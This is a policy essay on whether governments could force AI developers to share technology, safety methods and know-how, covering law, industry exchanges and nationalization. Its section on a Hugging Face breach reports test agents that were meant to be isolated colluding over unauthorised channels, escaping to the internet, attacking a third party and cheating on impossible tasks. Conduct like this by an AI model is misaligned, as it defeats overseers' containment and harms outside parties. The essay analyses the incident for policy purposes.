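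The Constitution protects individual researchers more firmly. The Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude, and in 1911 the Supreme Court struck down an Alabama law that in effect made it a crime for some workers to quit. When an employee breaks a contract, American courts generally award money rather than order the person back to work. The ban on involuntary servitude has exceptions, such as the military draft, but no existing law requires machine learning researchers to teach another company's staff.

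The DPA has the same limit. Its priority power does not cover employment contracts, and its reserve of industry executives consists of volunteers. An order could therefore require Anthropic to provide training sessions for a competitor, and Anthropic could instruct its engineers to run them, but any engineer could resign instead. In California, that engineer could then join a competitor and might be more useful there than in a compulsory class.

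### Does international law allow it?

Levine and Sarnoff argue that international law permits governments to compel companies to share trade secrets. The main treaty is TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. Article 39 requires countries to let companies prevent others from obtaining or using their secrets "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". A company that receives a secret under a lawful government order isn't obviously acting dishonestly. TRIPS also expressly bans compulsory licences for trademarks but has no such ban for trade secrets.

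Critics reply that Article 39 would mean little if a government could avoid it by calling any transfer lawful. They also point out that TRIPS sets detailed conditions for licensing a patent without the owner's consent but none for trade secrets, so its drafters may never have considered compulsory licences for trade secrets. Disclosing a trade secret, unlike licensing a patent, is also hard to reverse.

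Levine and Sarnoff seem to have the better reading of the text, at least for an order that requires payment to the owner and confidentiality from the recipient. But the question matters less for OpenAI and Anthropic than for vaccine makers, because TRIPS obliges a country to protect companies based in other member countries and puts little limit on how the United States treats its own. It would matter if a European or Asian government tried to make an American developer share. The United States has also agreed with Canada and Mexico that none of them will demand source code as a condition of selling software, except in specific investigations and similar cases.

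### The European Union

At the end of 2025, the EU adopted a regulation on compulsory licensing during crises. It covers patents and closely related rights, but it doesn't let the European Commission force a company to disclose trade secrets, a limit Gurgula and McDonagh noted in the provisional agreement. It also applies only after the EU has declared certain kinds of crisis, so in ordinary times the Commission couldn't use it to grant even a patent licence.

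The AI Act gives regulators more access to a developer's secrets, but only for supervision. The Commission can demand technical documents and request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to evaluate it. Officials have to keep what they learn confidential and can't give it to a competitor.

European competition law is the more promising route. In 2004 the European Commission ordered Microsoft to disclose the secret protocols that Windows computers and servers used to communicate, so that competitors' servers could work with them. A trustee judged Microsoft's early documentation unusable, and the Commission fined the company €280.5 million in 2006 for failing to comply. An EU court upheld the order in 2007. By the Commission's account, Microsoft fully complied only in October 2007, more than three years after the order.

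The European Commission's Microsoft case is one of the clearest examples of a democratic government making an unwilling company disclose valuable secrets to its competitors. However, the secrets were fully codified, and competitors needed them to connect with Windows rather than to copy it. To order a developer to disclose its training recipe, the Commission would have to show that competitors couldn't realistically compete without it. That would be hard to show while open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months.

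### The United Kingdom

Britain matters because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The Patents Act 1977 lets the government use patents for public services in return for payment, much like section 1498. In a serious emergency, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 also lets ministers make regulations that requisition property, with or without compensation. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days, and they lapse after 30 days unless ministers make new ones. Thirty days might be long enough to copy a weights file but not to teach a competitor how to train a model. Parliament could also pass a new law to compel sharing. British courts can't strike down an act of Parliament, though they could declare it incompatible with the human right to property.

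### China

Chinese law gives officials broader powers and gives companies fewer ways to resist them. The National Defense Mobilization Law lets the state requisition civilian resources, and the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work. Rules from 2023 make providers of generative AI explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors. Officials could probably obtain DeepSeek's weights or records without a new law. It is much less clear that they could make DeepSeek's engineers teach their counterparts at Alibaba well, because the engineers would still have reasons to hold back. Officials may also have less need to try, because DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot already publish the weights of many of their models.

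### Pressure without an order to share

In autumn 2026 the Trump administration relied on agreement and pressure instead of ordering AI developers to share. The Associated Press reported that on 29 September the president signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. Executive Order 14409 and its framework do not compel developers either.

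An auditor may learn a lot about how a developer works, but an audit doesn't transfer that knowledge to other developers. To get developers to share, the administration could combine its existing tools. It could offer large contracts to companies that join a section 708 agreement, threaten to exclude those that refuse, and protect members from antitrust suits. Legally, each company would be signing voluntarily, as the aircraft makers did in 1917.

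If the government punished a company for its public statements, courts might object, as the California court did in Anthropic's case. They would have less reason to object to ordinary contract bargaining. The bigger difficulty would be that a pool member could still keep its training recipe to itself.

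## Would safety techniques be easier to share than capabilities?

A developer usually has less reason to hide its safety techniques than how it trains its models, because sharing a safety technique rarely loses it many sales. These techniques are methods for making a model behave as intended, testing whether it does, or limiting the harm when it doesn't. But they don't spread to competitors the way capabilities do. Chris Meserole told Congress that distillation copies a model's abilities without its safeguards (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Someone therefore has to share the techniques deliberately, and some kinds are much easier to share than others.

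| Technique | What a developer can write down | What the recipient must adapt | What the recipient must spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and test sets | Nearly everything, including causes, test questions and scoring rules | Very little, though it has to check its own systems for the same weakness | Staff time |
| Evaluation methods | Code, scenarios and instructions for grading | Message formats, tools and grading | Staff time and some computing |
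| Safeguards around a model | Software, rules and examples for training filters | Alarm thresholds and links to its own systems | Computing for as long as the model runs, and staff to answer alarms |
| Alignment training | Principles, training examples and graders | Most settings, because its model starts with different habits | Training runs, and tests for side effects |
| Interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings | Code and the general method | Almost every finding about a particular model | A new analysis of each model |

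OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents on how their models should behave. A competitor could easily copy either document, but to use it for alignment training, the competitor would have to turn the principles into training examples and graders, then find out whether its own model had learned the principles or only learned to sound as if it had.

Among safety techniques, interpretability tools transfer least well from one company's model to another's. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, hundreds of small networks that break the internal activity of its Gemma 2 models into parts that people can sometimes understand. Training them took about 15% as much computing as training the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Anyone can download them, but they are of little use on another company's model, so a competitor would have to train its own.

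### Testing each other's models

Evaluation methods have had the best public trial of sharing. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of four OpenAI models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (OpenAI, 2025). Each company used the other's models through the public API, without receiving the weights, and both relaxed some filters that would have blocked the tests.

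Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too willing to help simulated users with dangerous requests. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in its tests of whether models invent facts. OpenAI said that Anthropic's results mostly matched problems it was already working on, so the exchange may have mainly confirmed known problems.

The tests needed some adapting. People at OpenAI had written some of the test conversations while attacking particular OpenAI models. The company replayed these conversations unchanged to Claude, so they may have missed weaknesses specific to Claude. OpenAI's automatic grader also made mistakes. On one test of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), Claude did about as well as OpenAI's o3 once OpenAI allowed for those errors. Anthropic left out o3-pro because its tools didn't work with the interface o3-pro required.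 Even so, OpenAI called the tests straightforward to run overall.

One of Anthropic's tools, an automated auditor, depended not only on its code but also on a model that other companies couldn't obtain. The auditor was an AI that played the user and invented situations to draw out bad behaviour, and it ran on a version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Such tools don't always need a restricted model, since in October 2025 Anthropic released a similar one, Petri, that works with ordinary public models.

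Commercial secrecy also limited the tests. OpenAI's report quotes Claude's reasoning, but Anthropic couldn't run tests that depend on reading the private reasoning of OpenAI's models. This reasoning can show a safety tester why a model did something, but hiding it also makes distillation (training another model on its output) harder.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body founded in 2023, runs a permanent information exchange. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that by February 2026 the members had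 exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols.

The agreement also limits what a recipient may do with the information. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all for safety and security. For example, a member may use what it learns to create training data that fixes a known weakness in its own model. Outsiders would struggle to check compliance, but a developer has few other uses for a list of jailbreaks. The same restriction would be much less convincing for a training recipe, because engineers couldn't forget what they had learned.

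The Forum says the exchange has led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it gives no figures, and those companies fund it. A commenter in the online thread *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the members enforce it. xAI and the Chinese developers don't belong to the Forum, which so far has said only that it intends to try sharing with frontier companies that aren't members.

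### What competitors may tell one another

The Forum designed its exchange to comply with antitrust law. The Sherman Act allows competitors to discuss safety but forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. Warning competitors about a new jailbreak carries little legal risk, but exchanging prices, launch dates or research plans carries a lot. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed exchanges of cyber-threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Some AI safety information is harder to classify. A developer that tells a competitor its unreleased model can find unknown software flaws by itself is both giving a safety warning and previewing a product.

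In 1955 the main American car makers agreed to license their pollution-control patents to one another without royalties. The Justice Department sued in 1969, alleging that they had conspired to delay the controls so that none had to fear a competitor installing a better device first. The companies settled without admitting this, and the settlement restricted their exchange of confidential information about the devices. No court tested the allegation, but the case is a discouraging precedent for a pool of safety patents.

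Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. Companies had less guidance after December 2024, when the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

The legal risk is greatest if developers agree to slow down together, because that would restrict what they sell. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for pacing development. Experts quoted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) said that no company could credibly slow down alone. Developers would need legal protection far more for a joint delay than for an exchange of test results, and section 708 of the DPA might provide it.

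### Reporting the Hugging Face attack

Companies find it harder to be open about their own failures. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, when AI agents it had meant to keep apart began exchanging messages. They got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. On 26 August OpenAI and two research groups it had invited to investigate, METR and Redwood Research, published reports. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) compares the accounts.

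| Party | What it disclosed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | A technical account with lines of code and evidence from its systems | OpenAI's side of the attack, which it couldn't see |
| OpenAI | A timeline, likely causes, and safeguards it hadn't been using | The exact instructions to the agents, and details of how it trained the main model |
| METR and Redwood | How about 1,200 agents communicated and 700 joined the attack | Much of the agents' reasoning in its original words, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and repairs were adequate |

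OpenAI controlled much of what METR and Redwood could say. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received records of about 1,300 agents' work, including the agents' private reasoning. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could remove anything that wasn't already public. It limited them to 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, citing intellectual property, although their private report contained more than 100. They took no fee but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that some of their drafting decisions were affected by their wariness of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

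A reader of the online version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, called these terms extremely restrictive and suggested that the law should require investigations of serious incidents. Such a law would address the main weakness of METR's position, its need for the company's permission to come back.

Other developers could still learn much from the reports. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Some tasks were probably impossible, but the agents rarely gave up, and many looked for ways to cheat instead. Any developer can check its own tests for impossible tasks and reward its models for saying they are stuck. OpenAI also reported one of the software flaws to the program's maker. This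 is the easiest kind of sharing, because a single repair can protect every customer.

OpenAI already had one of the techniques that might have stopped the attack. It used automated monitors to read the reasoning of many of its models, but it hadn't turned them on for these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This comparison favors the monitors, because OpenAI had improved them using what it learned from the attack. An order to share monitoring methods wouldn't have helped OpenAI, but a rule requiring developers to monitor their models during tests might have.

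### The case for compulsion

A mistake in someone else's test harmed Hugging Face. METR notes that agents from other companies have also set up unauthorised message boards, so a solution one developer finds could help the rest.

To use invented numbers, suppose five developers each have an independent 4% chance of causing a serious incident in a given year, and one of them finds a method that cuts its own chance to 1%.

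| Developers using the method | Chance of at least one incident in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 18.5% |
| One | 15.9% |
| All five | 4.9% |

The public gets most of the benefit only if the other four developers adopt the method, but the inventor has little commercial reason to help them. If the inventor would also lose little by sharing, a government can justify making it share. The example assumes that the method works equally well for everyone, which is reasonable for a lesson about impossible tasks but not for alignment training.

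### The case against compulsion

Some safety techniques also make models more capable or useful. OpenAI trained models on human feedback partly to make them follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. An order to share alignment methods would therefore have given competitors a major product improvement. OpenAI published the method voluntarily, but might not today.

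The graders that OpenAI has been expanding since the attack raise the same problem. They judge both whether a model completed a task and how, which makes cheating harder, so a competitor could also use them to train a more capable model.

Disclosure can also help people or models get round a safeguard. The ExploitGym paper and code were public, as is normal in research, and OpenAI's agents used them to work out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. A developer can safely say that it monitors its models by reading their reasoning and checking their actions, but an exact list of what sets off an alarm would help an attacker avoid detection. A confidential exchange like the Forum's suits such details better than publication, although each new recipient adds to the risk of a leak.

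The argument that sharing weakens the incentive to invest is less persuasive for safety than for capabilities, because a developer still needs safeguards to prevent its own accidents. Compulsion could more easily discourage companies from looking for problems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI the same week the company published its findings. The Forum warns that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to reporting duties. A company that hardly monitors its models will have few incidents to report, so a reporting law also needs to require monitoring.

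These objections are strongest against forced sharing of alignment training and detailed safeguards, and weakest against forced sharing of incident reports. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, similarly recommends letting developers decide whether to publish the science behind AI progress, but requiring them to report incidents and explain how they manage risks.

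The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would make developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. OpenAI could have met that deadline with the basic facts, since it acknowledged its role a day after discovering it. Its full report took another five weeks. METR thinks investigating root causes could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A law would therefore need a second, later deadline for reporting causes and remedies. It would also need to specify which findings the government should share with other developers so that they can learn from them.

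### The autumn 2026 measures

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to the idea. ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment. The White House accord followed on 29 September. In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. The plan came as a federal task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

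| Measure | Who would look inside a developer | What competitors would learn | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside specialists | Whatever the evaluators may publish | A public promise by two companies |
| White House accord | An outside auditor, alongside a board committee | Nothing directly | Voluntary, with no enforcement in court |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation's proposal | The federal government | Whatever the government publishes | None unless the government adopts it |

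Embedded evaluators could do the most to spread safety techniques. An evaluator who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic would notice if one lacked a safeguard that the other relied on, and could recommend it without revealing a training recipe. But the synthetic rubber programme gave a similar role to one technical adviser, and newcomers still struggled to get the information they needed. Evaluators would need enough time, and permission to pass on general lessons. METR's six days at OpenAI are a useful precedent for giving evaluators access, but a weak one for making them independent.

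An auditor under the accord would have a narrower job, but might have caught the gap that mattered in July by asking whether OpenAI's monitoring covered its internal tests. The disclosure proposal mainly concerns capabilities, since it would show the government how much of the work of building AI is now done by AI. Fist and colleagues would keep disclosure voluntary. A legal requirement would give the government more consistent figures, but it wouldn't by itself give any developer a better safeguard.

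### Sharing with a rival state

After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a continuing dialogue, according to Axios. Such a channel can be useful without carrying any valuable technology. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, officials in Beijing could easily have taken them for American government hackers. The United States might have prevented retaliation by quickly telling Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack and how to recognise the agents. China would still have had to believe this, though, and a government that had ordered an attack could send the same message.

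Neither government is likely to send the other its detailed safeguards, which could reveal what its models can do and how to get past their defences. The nuclear powers found that sharing the general idea of a safeguard could be enough. In 1962 an American defence official, John McNaughton, publicly described locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to adopt them. Soviet engineers could build their own locks without the American design.

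Equipment is harder to share. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million after 2001 helping Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons, but hadn't handed over its most advanced locks. Pakistani officials also feared that American devices might contain a hidden off switch. A Chinese developer would have similar doubts about American monitoring software, and would probably prefer to write its own from a general description.

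Methods for verifying an AI agreement work only if both sides understand and trust them. Fist and colleagues describe chips that report what they are running, spot checks on computations, and power meters that show what kind of work a data centre is doing. They say that none of this technology is mature and that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people are working on it. The United States and China would have good reason to develop these tools together, since neither would accept a limit on AI training that only the other could check.

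## Would direct control transfer what licensing and pooling cannot?

A licence or a pool leaves each developer in charge of its own staff, so a developer ordered to teach a competitor can teach it badly. Direct control removes part of that problem. If the government owned both OpenAI and Anthropic, engineers at each company could explain their methods to engineers at the other without costing their employer sales. The government could also put the teams, records and computers in one place, but it still couldn't make anybody stay or try hard.

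### From a few shares to a national project

Owning part of a company doesn't always bring control. According to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*, the US government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025 and got no board seat. President Trump has said he might do something similar with OpenAI and Anthropic. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a plan for OpenAI to donate shares to a public fund. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill that would take half the stock of the most important AI companies as a one-time tax (Morin, 2026). These proposals are mostly about sharing profits, though half the stock could also bring control if the shares carried votes.

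| Form of control | What the government gains | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Minority shareholding | A share of the profits and some votes | Access to weights, records or staff |
| Golden share, a special share with a veto | Power to block certain decisions, such as a sale or a risky release | Power to make the company do anything |
| Board seats | Inside information, and a say in strategy and the choice of chief executive | Day-to-day technical decisions |
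| Supervised contract | Officials on site, and records of the work it pays for | Everything the company does for other customers |
| Seizure or full purchase | Weights, code, data, recipes, records and data centres | Employees who resign, or who stay and do less |
| Merged national project | All of that from several developers, with their teams working together | The same employees, and any domestic competitor to compare results with |

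A director chosen by the government would find it hard to justify giving a training recipe to a competitor, because directors have to act in the interests of the company and its shareholders. Full government ownership would avoid this conflict.

Direct control also keeps working teams together, at least at first. In the FTC's merger cases, buyers of ongoing businesses succeeded more often than buyers of selected assets, and a government that took over a whole developer would be getting an ongoing business. A merged project could also let researchers from different companies work side by side for months, compared with the few days the Russian physicist spent working that way in Glasgow.

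### How coercion could wear a developer down

jhallard thinks a government that forced its way in would destroy much of what it wanted. His name is John Allard, and Allard's personal website describes a job as a software engineer at OpenAI, on the team that runs the service through which other companies' software uses its models. In that job he was not one of the researchers who train the models.

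In jhallard's hypothetical scenario, the government demands Anthropic's current model on the government's terms and gets it. Within about three months, competitors are selling better models. The government then demands the newest model and forces Anthropic to retrain it to accept military work.

The retraining takes twice as long as usual, even without a strike, because employees work fewer late nights, write memos to protect themselves and stop taking the initiative. Over the next month, three or four senior people resign, probably starting with researchers who had worked on the behaviour the government wanted removed. Their colleagues take over fragile systems they don't know well, which slows other projects too.

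Investors would then worry. jhallard says frontier developers are valued at about 25 times their revenue, so one with $40 billion in revenue would be worth $1 trillion. If fear of seizure cut the multiple to 10, its value would fall to $400 billion even if it kept every customer. It would struggle to raise money for computing power it had already agreed to buy, and the government would have to rescue it. In return, the government would want board seats, regular reports and security clearances, which would slow the work further. As the shares fell, employees who had come for the money would leave, customers would follow, and the government would be left controlling a company that was no longer at the frontier.

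jhallard's account is informed reasoning rather than measurement, and he says he made up the specifics. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tests only the beginning of that account. *I Actually Do Think It Was A Coup* (Day, 2026), a polemic against closed AI developers, says Anthropic sold $81.3 billion of stock in the largest IPO on record nine months after the Pentagon threatened to use the DPA. If that figure is right, a public fight with the government didn't frighten investors away. But the Pentagon had only tried to change Anthropic's terms and then to exclude it as a supplier. An attempt to seize the company might have frightened investors much more.

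jhallard's point about financial commitments has better support. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece published before the offering, cites reports that Anthropic had committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade and couldn't cancel about 80% of it. A company with more than $400 billion of unavoidable bills needs investors and customers to trust it for years.

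jhallard also gives a good argument against his own conclusion. Developers are automating more and more of their research. A developer that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers may break under pressure, whereas one with 15 executives overseeing automated research would be much more like an ordinary defence contractor. Governments know how to put pressure on executives, whom they can replace or hold personally liable. jhallard therefore thinks a government might get more by waiting than by acting now.

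His figures of 200 and 15 are only illustrations, and automation could have the opposite effect for a while. If a developer came to depend on its last 50 researchers, each would have more power to obstruct the government than any one of 200 does today.

### The case for taking control

A takeover would do much less damage if the company were already failing. In August 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders proposed one for that situation in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They would split each company in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory, supervised by Congress. Local or regional public utilities would run the data centres and charge regulated prices.

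Supporters of public AI expect it to give the public open, ad-free models trained only on properly licensed data. Public developers could also stop duplicating one another's enormous training runs. Spain, Switzerland and Singapore already have public AI laboratories, but none has produced a model that competes with the best American ones.

A market collapse would weaken several of jhallard's objections. Investors would already have left, so a takeover couldn't drive them away. The government would owe shareholders little compensation. If the whole industry was in trouble, researchers who disliked working for the state would have fewer private companies to go to.

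The collapse hasn't happened, and without it the plan would be very expensive. Before Anthropic's offering, Common Dreams cited reports that valued the company at nearly $2 trillion. At that price, half of it would cost about $1 trillion, five times the $200 billion federal research portfolio that Schneier and Sanders mention.

Schneier and Sanders also want to match researchers' pay to the civil service and let anyone who objects leave. This is the weakest part of the plan if the government wants the staff's judgement as well as the files. Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, had already ridiculed an earlier proposal for assuming that "more affordable mission-driven staff" exist in AI. He may be too pessimistic about some of the most important people. jhallard says that many core researchers are already rich and care more about the mission and the work than about another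 million dollars. They might accept a lower salary for a public project they believed in, but probably not from a government that had just forced out their managers. The plan could drop the pay rule and keep the laboratories, since private contractors run nearly all of the Energy Department's national laboratories and employ their staff outside the civil service.

Public data centres would be easier to achieve, because a government can own a data centre, like a dam, for decades without needing its original designers. In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim cites the dam and factories that the US government began building at Muscle Shoals during the First World War because American companies couldn't use Germany's Haber-Bosch process. Congress rejected Henry Ford's 1921 offer to take them over, and the site later became part of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company.

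Others would not wait for a crash. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that AI is a weapon of mass destruction and shouldn't belong to oligarchs. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) sets out, then rejects, a more detailed argument made by advocates of a single national project. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) They argue that one project could combine all the developers' computing power. Its managers wouldn't have to rush a release to beat an American competitor, and it would have fewer separate systems to defend against spies. If pooling computers increased the American lead over China, the project could slow down once the models became dangerous and still stay ahead.

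That last step depends on how China responds. Forethought suspects that China would merge its own developers and try harder to steal American weights, in which case the lead might not grow.

Governments could also build a joint project without seizing anything. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that countries other than the United States and China voluntarily pool their computers, data and researchers. It counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in such countries. These are only potential recruits, and many presumably live in the United States and would have to move. Still, having to recruit staff would show early on whether researchers want to take part.

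### Soft nationalization

Many analysts expect governments to combine smaller powers, such as reporting rules, early access to models, security clearances and large contracts, rather than seize AI labs outright. They call this soft nationalization. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published in June 2026, argues that it has already begun in the United States.

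The essay expects control to tighten in stages. The government first learns what developers are doing, then gains a say in what they may release, and then brings some of their work inside secure facilities. It would consider seizure only if those measures failed or a crisis struck. Possible triggers include a model with alarming abilities, a large training run that officials discovered too late, or a sudden Chinese advance.

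Two events that June fit this description. An executive order created a voluntary 30-day period for developers to let the government examine new models before release. Without owning a share of Anthropic, the government also had the company temporarily restrict access to Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model, because officials believed that users could get round its safeguards. Anthropic thought the problem was too limited to justify the restriction.

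This is a more likely path than seizure because it is cheaper and much easier to reverse. It gives the government access and influence, but the recipe and the people who understand it stay with the developer. A competitor gets nothing unless officials also order the developer to share. If small demands such as clearances and reporting duties together slow the work and make good researchers leave, the decline jhallard describes could happen without anyone deciding to nationalize the company.

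China has far more power to compel its companies, but according to The Cairo Review, it will hesitate for a similar reason. Chinese policy documents strongly emphasize attracting talent and supporting private firms, which suggests officials fear driving away the researchers they depend on. Officials can instead steer companies through public contracts and access to computing power.

### The Manhattan Project

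Between 1942 and 1946 the US government brought scientists, secret research and enormous factories under one military programme, and built an atomic bomb in about three years. Advocates of a national AI project often cite this programme. The army recruited many of its scientists from universities, because there was no atomic bomb industry whose companies it could seize. It hired private companies to build and run the plants. Du Pont, which had taken so long to master German dyes, built the plutonium works at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar.

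Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. In *Los Alamos From Below*, Feynman recalls that Bob Wilson told him about the secret work at Princeton and invited him to a meeting that afternoon. Feynman refused and went back to his thesis, but a few minutes later he was pacing the floor, thinking about Hitler with an atomic bomb, and he went to the meeting. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944, after learning that Germany had given up on the bomb. Nearly everyone else stayed, so people who join a project may continue even after their original reason has gone.

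Feynman's memoir also gives an example of what orders can't achieve. The army had sent young soldiers with engineering ability to Los Alamos to run calculating machines, without telling them what the numbers were for. They finished three problems in nine months. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, then got permission for Feynman to tell them about the bomb. They began working at night without supervision, invented better methods, and completed nine problems in the next three months. Feynman was a famous storyteller and may have exaggerated, and some of the gain came from learning to run several problems at once. Even so, soldiers who couldn't resign apparently did far better work once they knew why it mattered.

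Secrecy was also dangerous. According to Feynman, the army officials in charge of the uranium plant at Oak Ridge knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and assumed that smaller amounts were safe. They didn't know that in water a far smaller amount could start a deadly reaction. The plant's staff couldn't store the material safely until Los Alamos insisted on explaining this to them. An AI project that kept its safety researchers away from its most secret models could make a similar mistake.

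### State control after the war

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made government control permanent. A civilian commission took over from the army and owned the country's bomb material and nearly all the plants that made it. Congress also abolished patents on inventions useful only for atomic weapons or producing their material, and promised just compensation to anyone who already held one. The 1917 pool, by contrast, had left patents with their owners.

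The act also made information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produced it, unless the commission released it. This "restricted data" rule gave the state broad control over what scientists could say, but it didn't require them to keep working. Oppenheimer and many other senior scientists left Los Alamos soon after the war. The laboratory recovered and tested a hydrogen bomb device in 1952, so an institution can survive losing its founders. But Los Alamos had years to rebuild, and no American competitor was ready to hire its remaining staff and overtake it.

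The government used its control to stop knowledge from spreading. The encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that the act shut out Britain and Canada even though both had contributed people and technology to the wartime project. Britain tested its own bomb in October 1952. William Penney, who led the work, had been at Los Alamos. The act could keep American documents from him, but he still knew what he had learned there. At home, the state's monopoly kept private companies from owning nuclear reactors until Congress changed the law in 1954.

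A government taking over AI would be in a weaker position than the US government was with the atomic bomb. Frontier developers already have private investors, competitors and millions of customers, and their researchers can easily find other well-paid work. The Manhattan Project had one clear goal, whereas an AI developer has to keep producing better models. The Atomic Energy Commission could limit who built weapons by controlling uranium and plutonium, which are hard to produce. Chips are a closer equivalent to those materials than model weights, which are easy to copy. A shared fear might still bring researchers together, but a government telling them to fear China probably wouldn't unite them as the threat from Hitler did in 1942.

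### What licensing avoids

Licensing leaves competing developers in place, and some of their value comes from trying different things. If three developers each back a different research idea with an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one idea works is 66%. A merged project could fund all three, but if its leaders chose only their favourite, the extra money and computers would have to raise that idea's chance from 30% to 66% to match the three competitors. Competitors also check one another's work, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 when they found faults in each other's models. A single project would have to arrange such criticism internally.

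A merger has a less certain effect on theft. If each holder of a set of weights faces a 2% yearly risk, the invented figure used earlier, three separate developers have a nearly 6% chance of at least one theft a year. A single project would reduce that chance if its own risk stayed lower. Forethought warns that it might not, because spies would concentrate on the one target and a very large project would have more buildings and people to protect. A successful thief would also get the best work of all three developers. An accident or a bad decision by the project's leaders would also do more harm, since nobody else in the country would have a comparable model to fall back on.

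Forethought considers concentrated power the most serious drawback of centralizing. A single project would have no domestic competitor with the skill to notice wrongdoing and a reason to expose it. Its leaders could keep the best models for themselves, or secretly train them to obey a particular person or faction. Congress could impose audits and limits, but Forethought has seen no plan that would reliably stop a powerful enough project from ignoring them. It therefore concludes, with little confidence, that centralizing would probably do more harm than good.

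This objection is weaker if the government takes over one developer and leaves the rest alone, or if the project has a narrow job. Forethought suggests a project that would only pre-train a model, the long first stage in which it learns from huge amounts of text, and test it for safety. Private companies would then adapt the model and compete to sell it. They would all start from the same weights, but few people outside the project would learn how to pre-train the next model.

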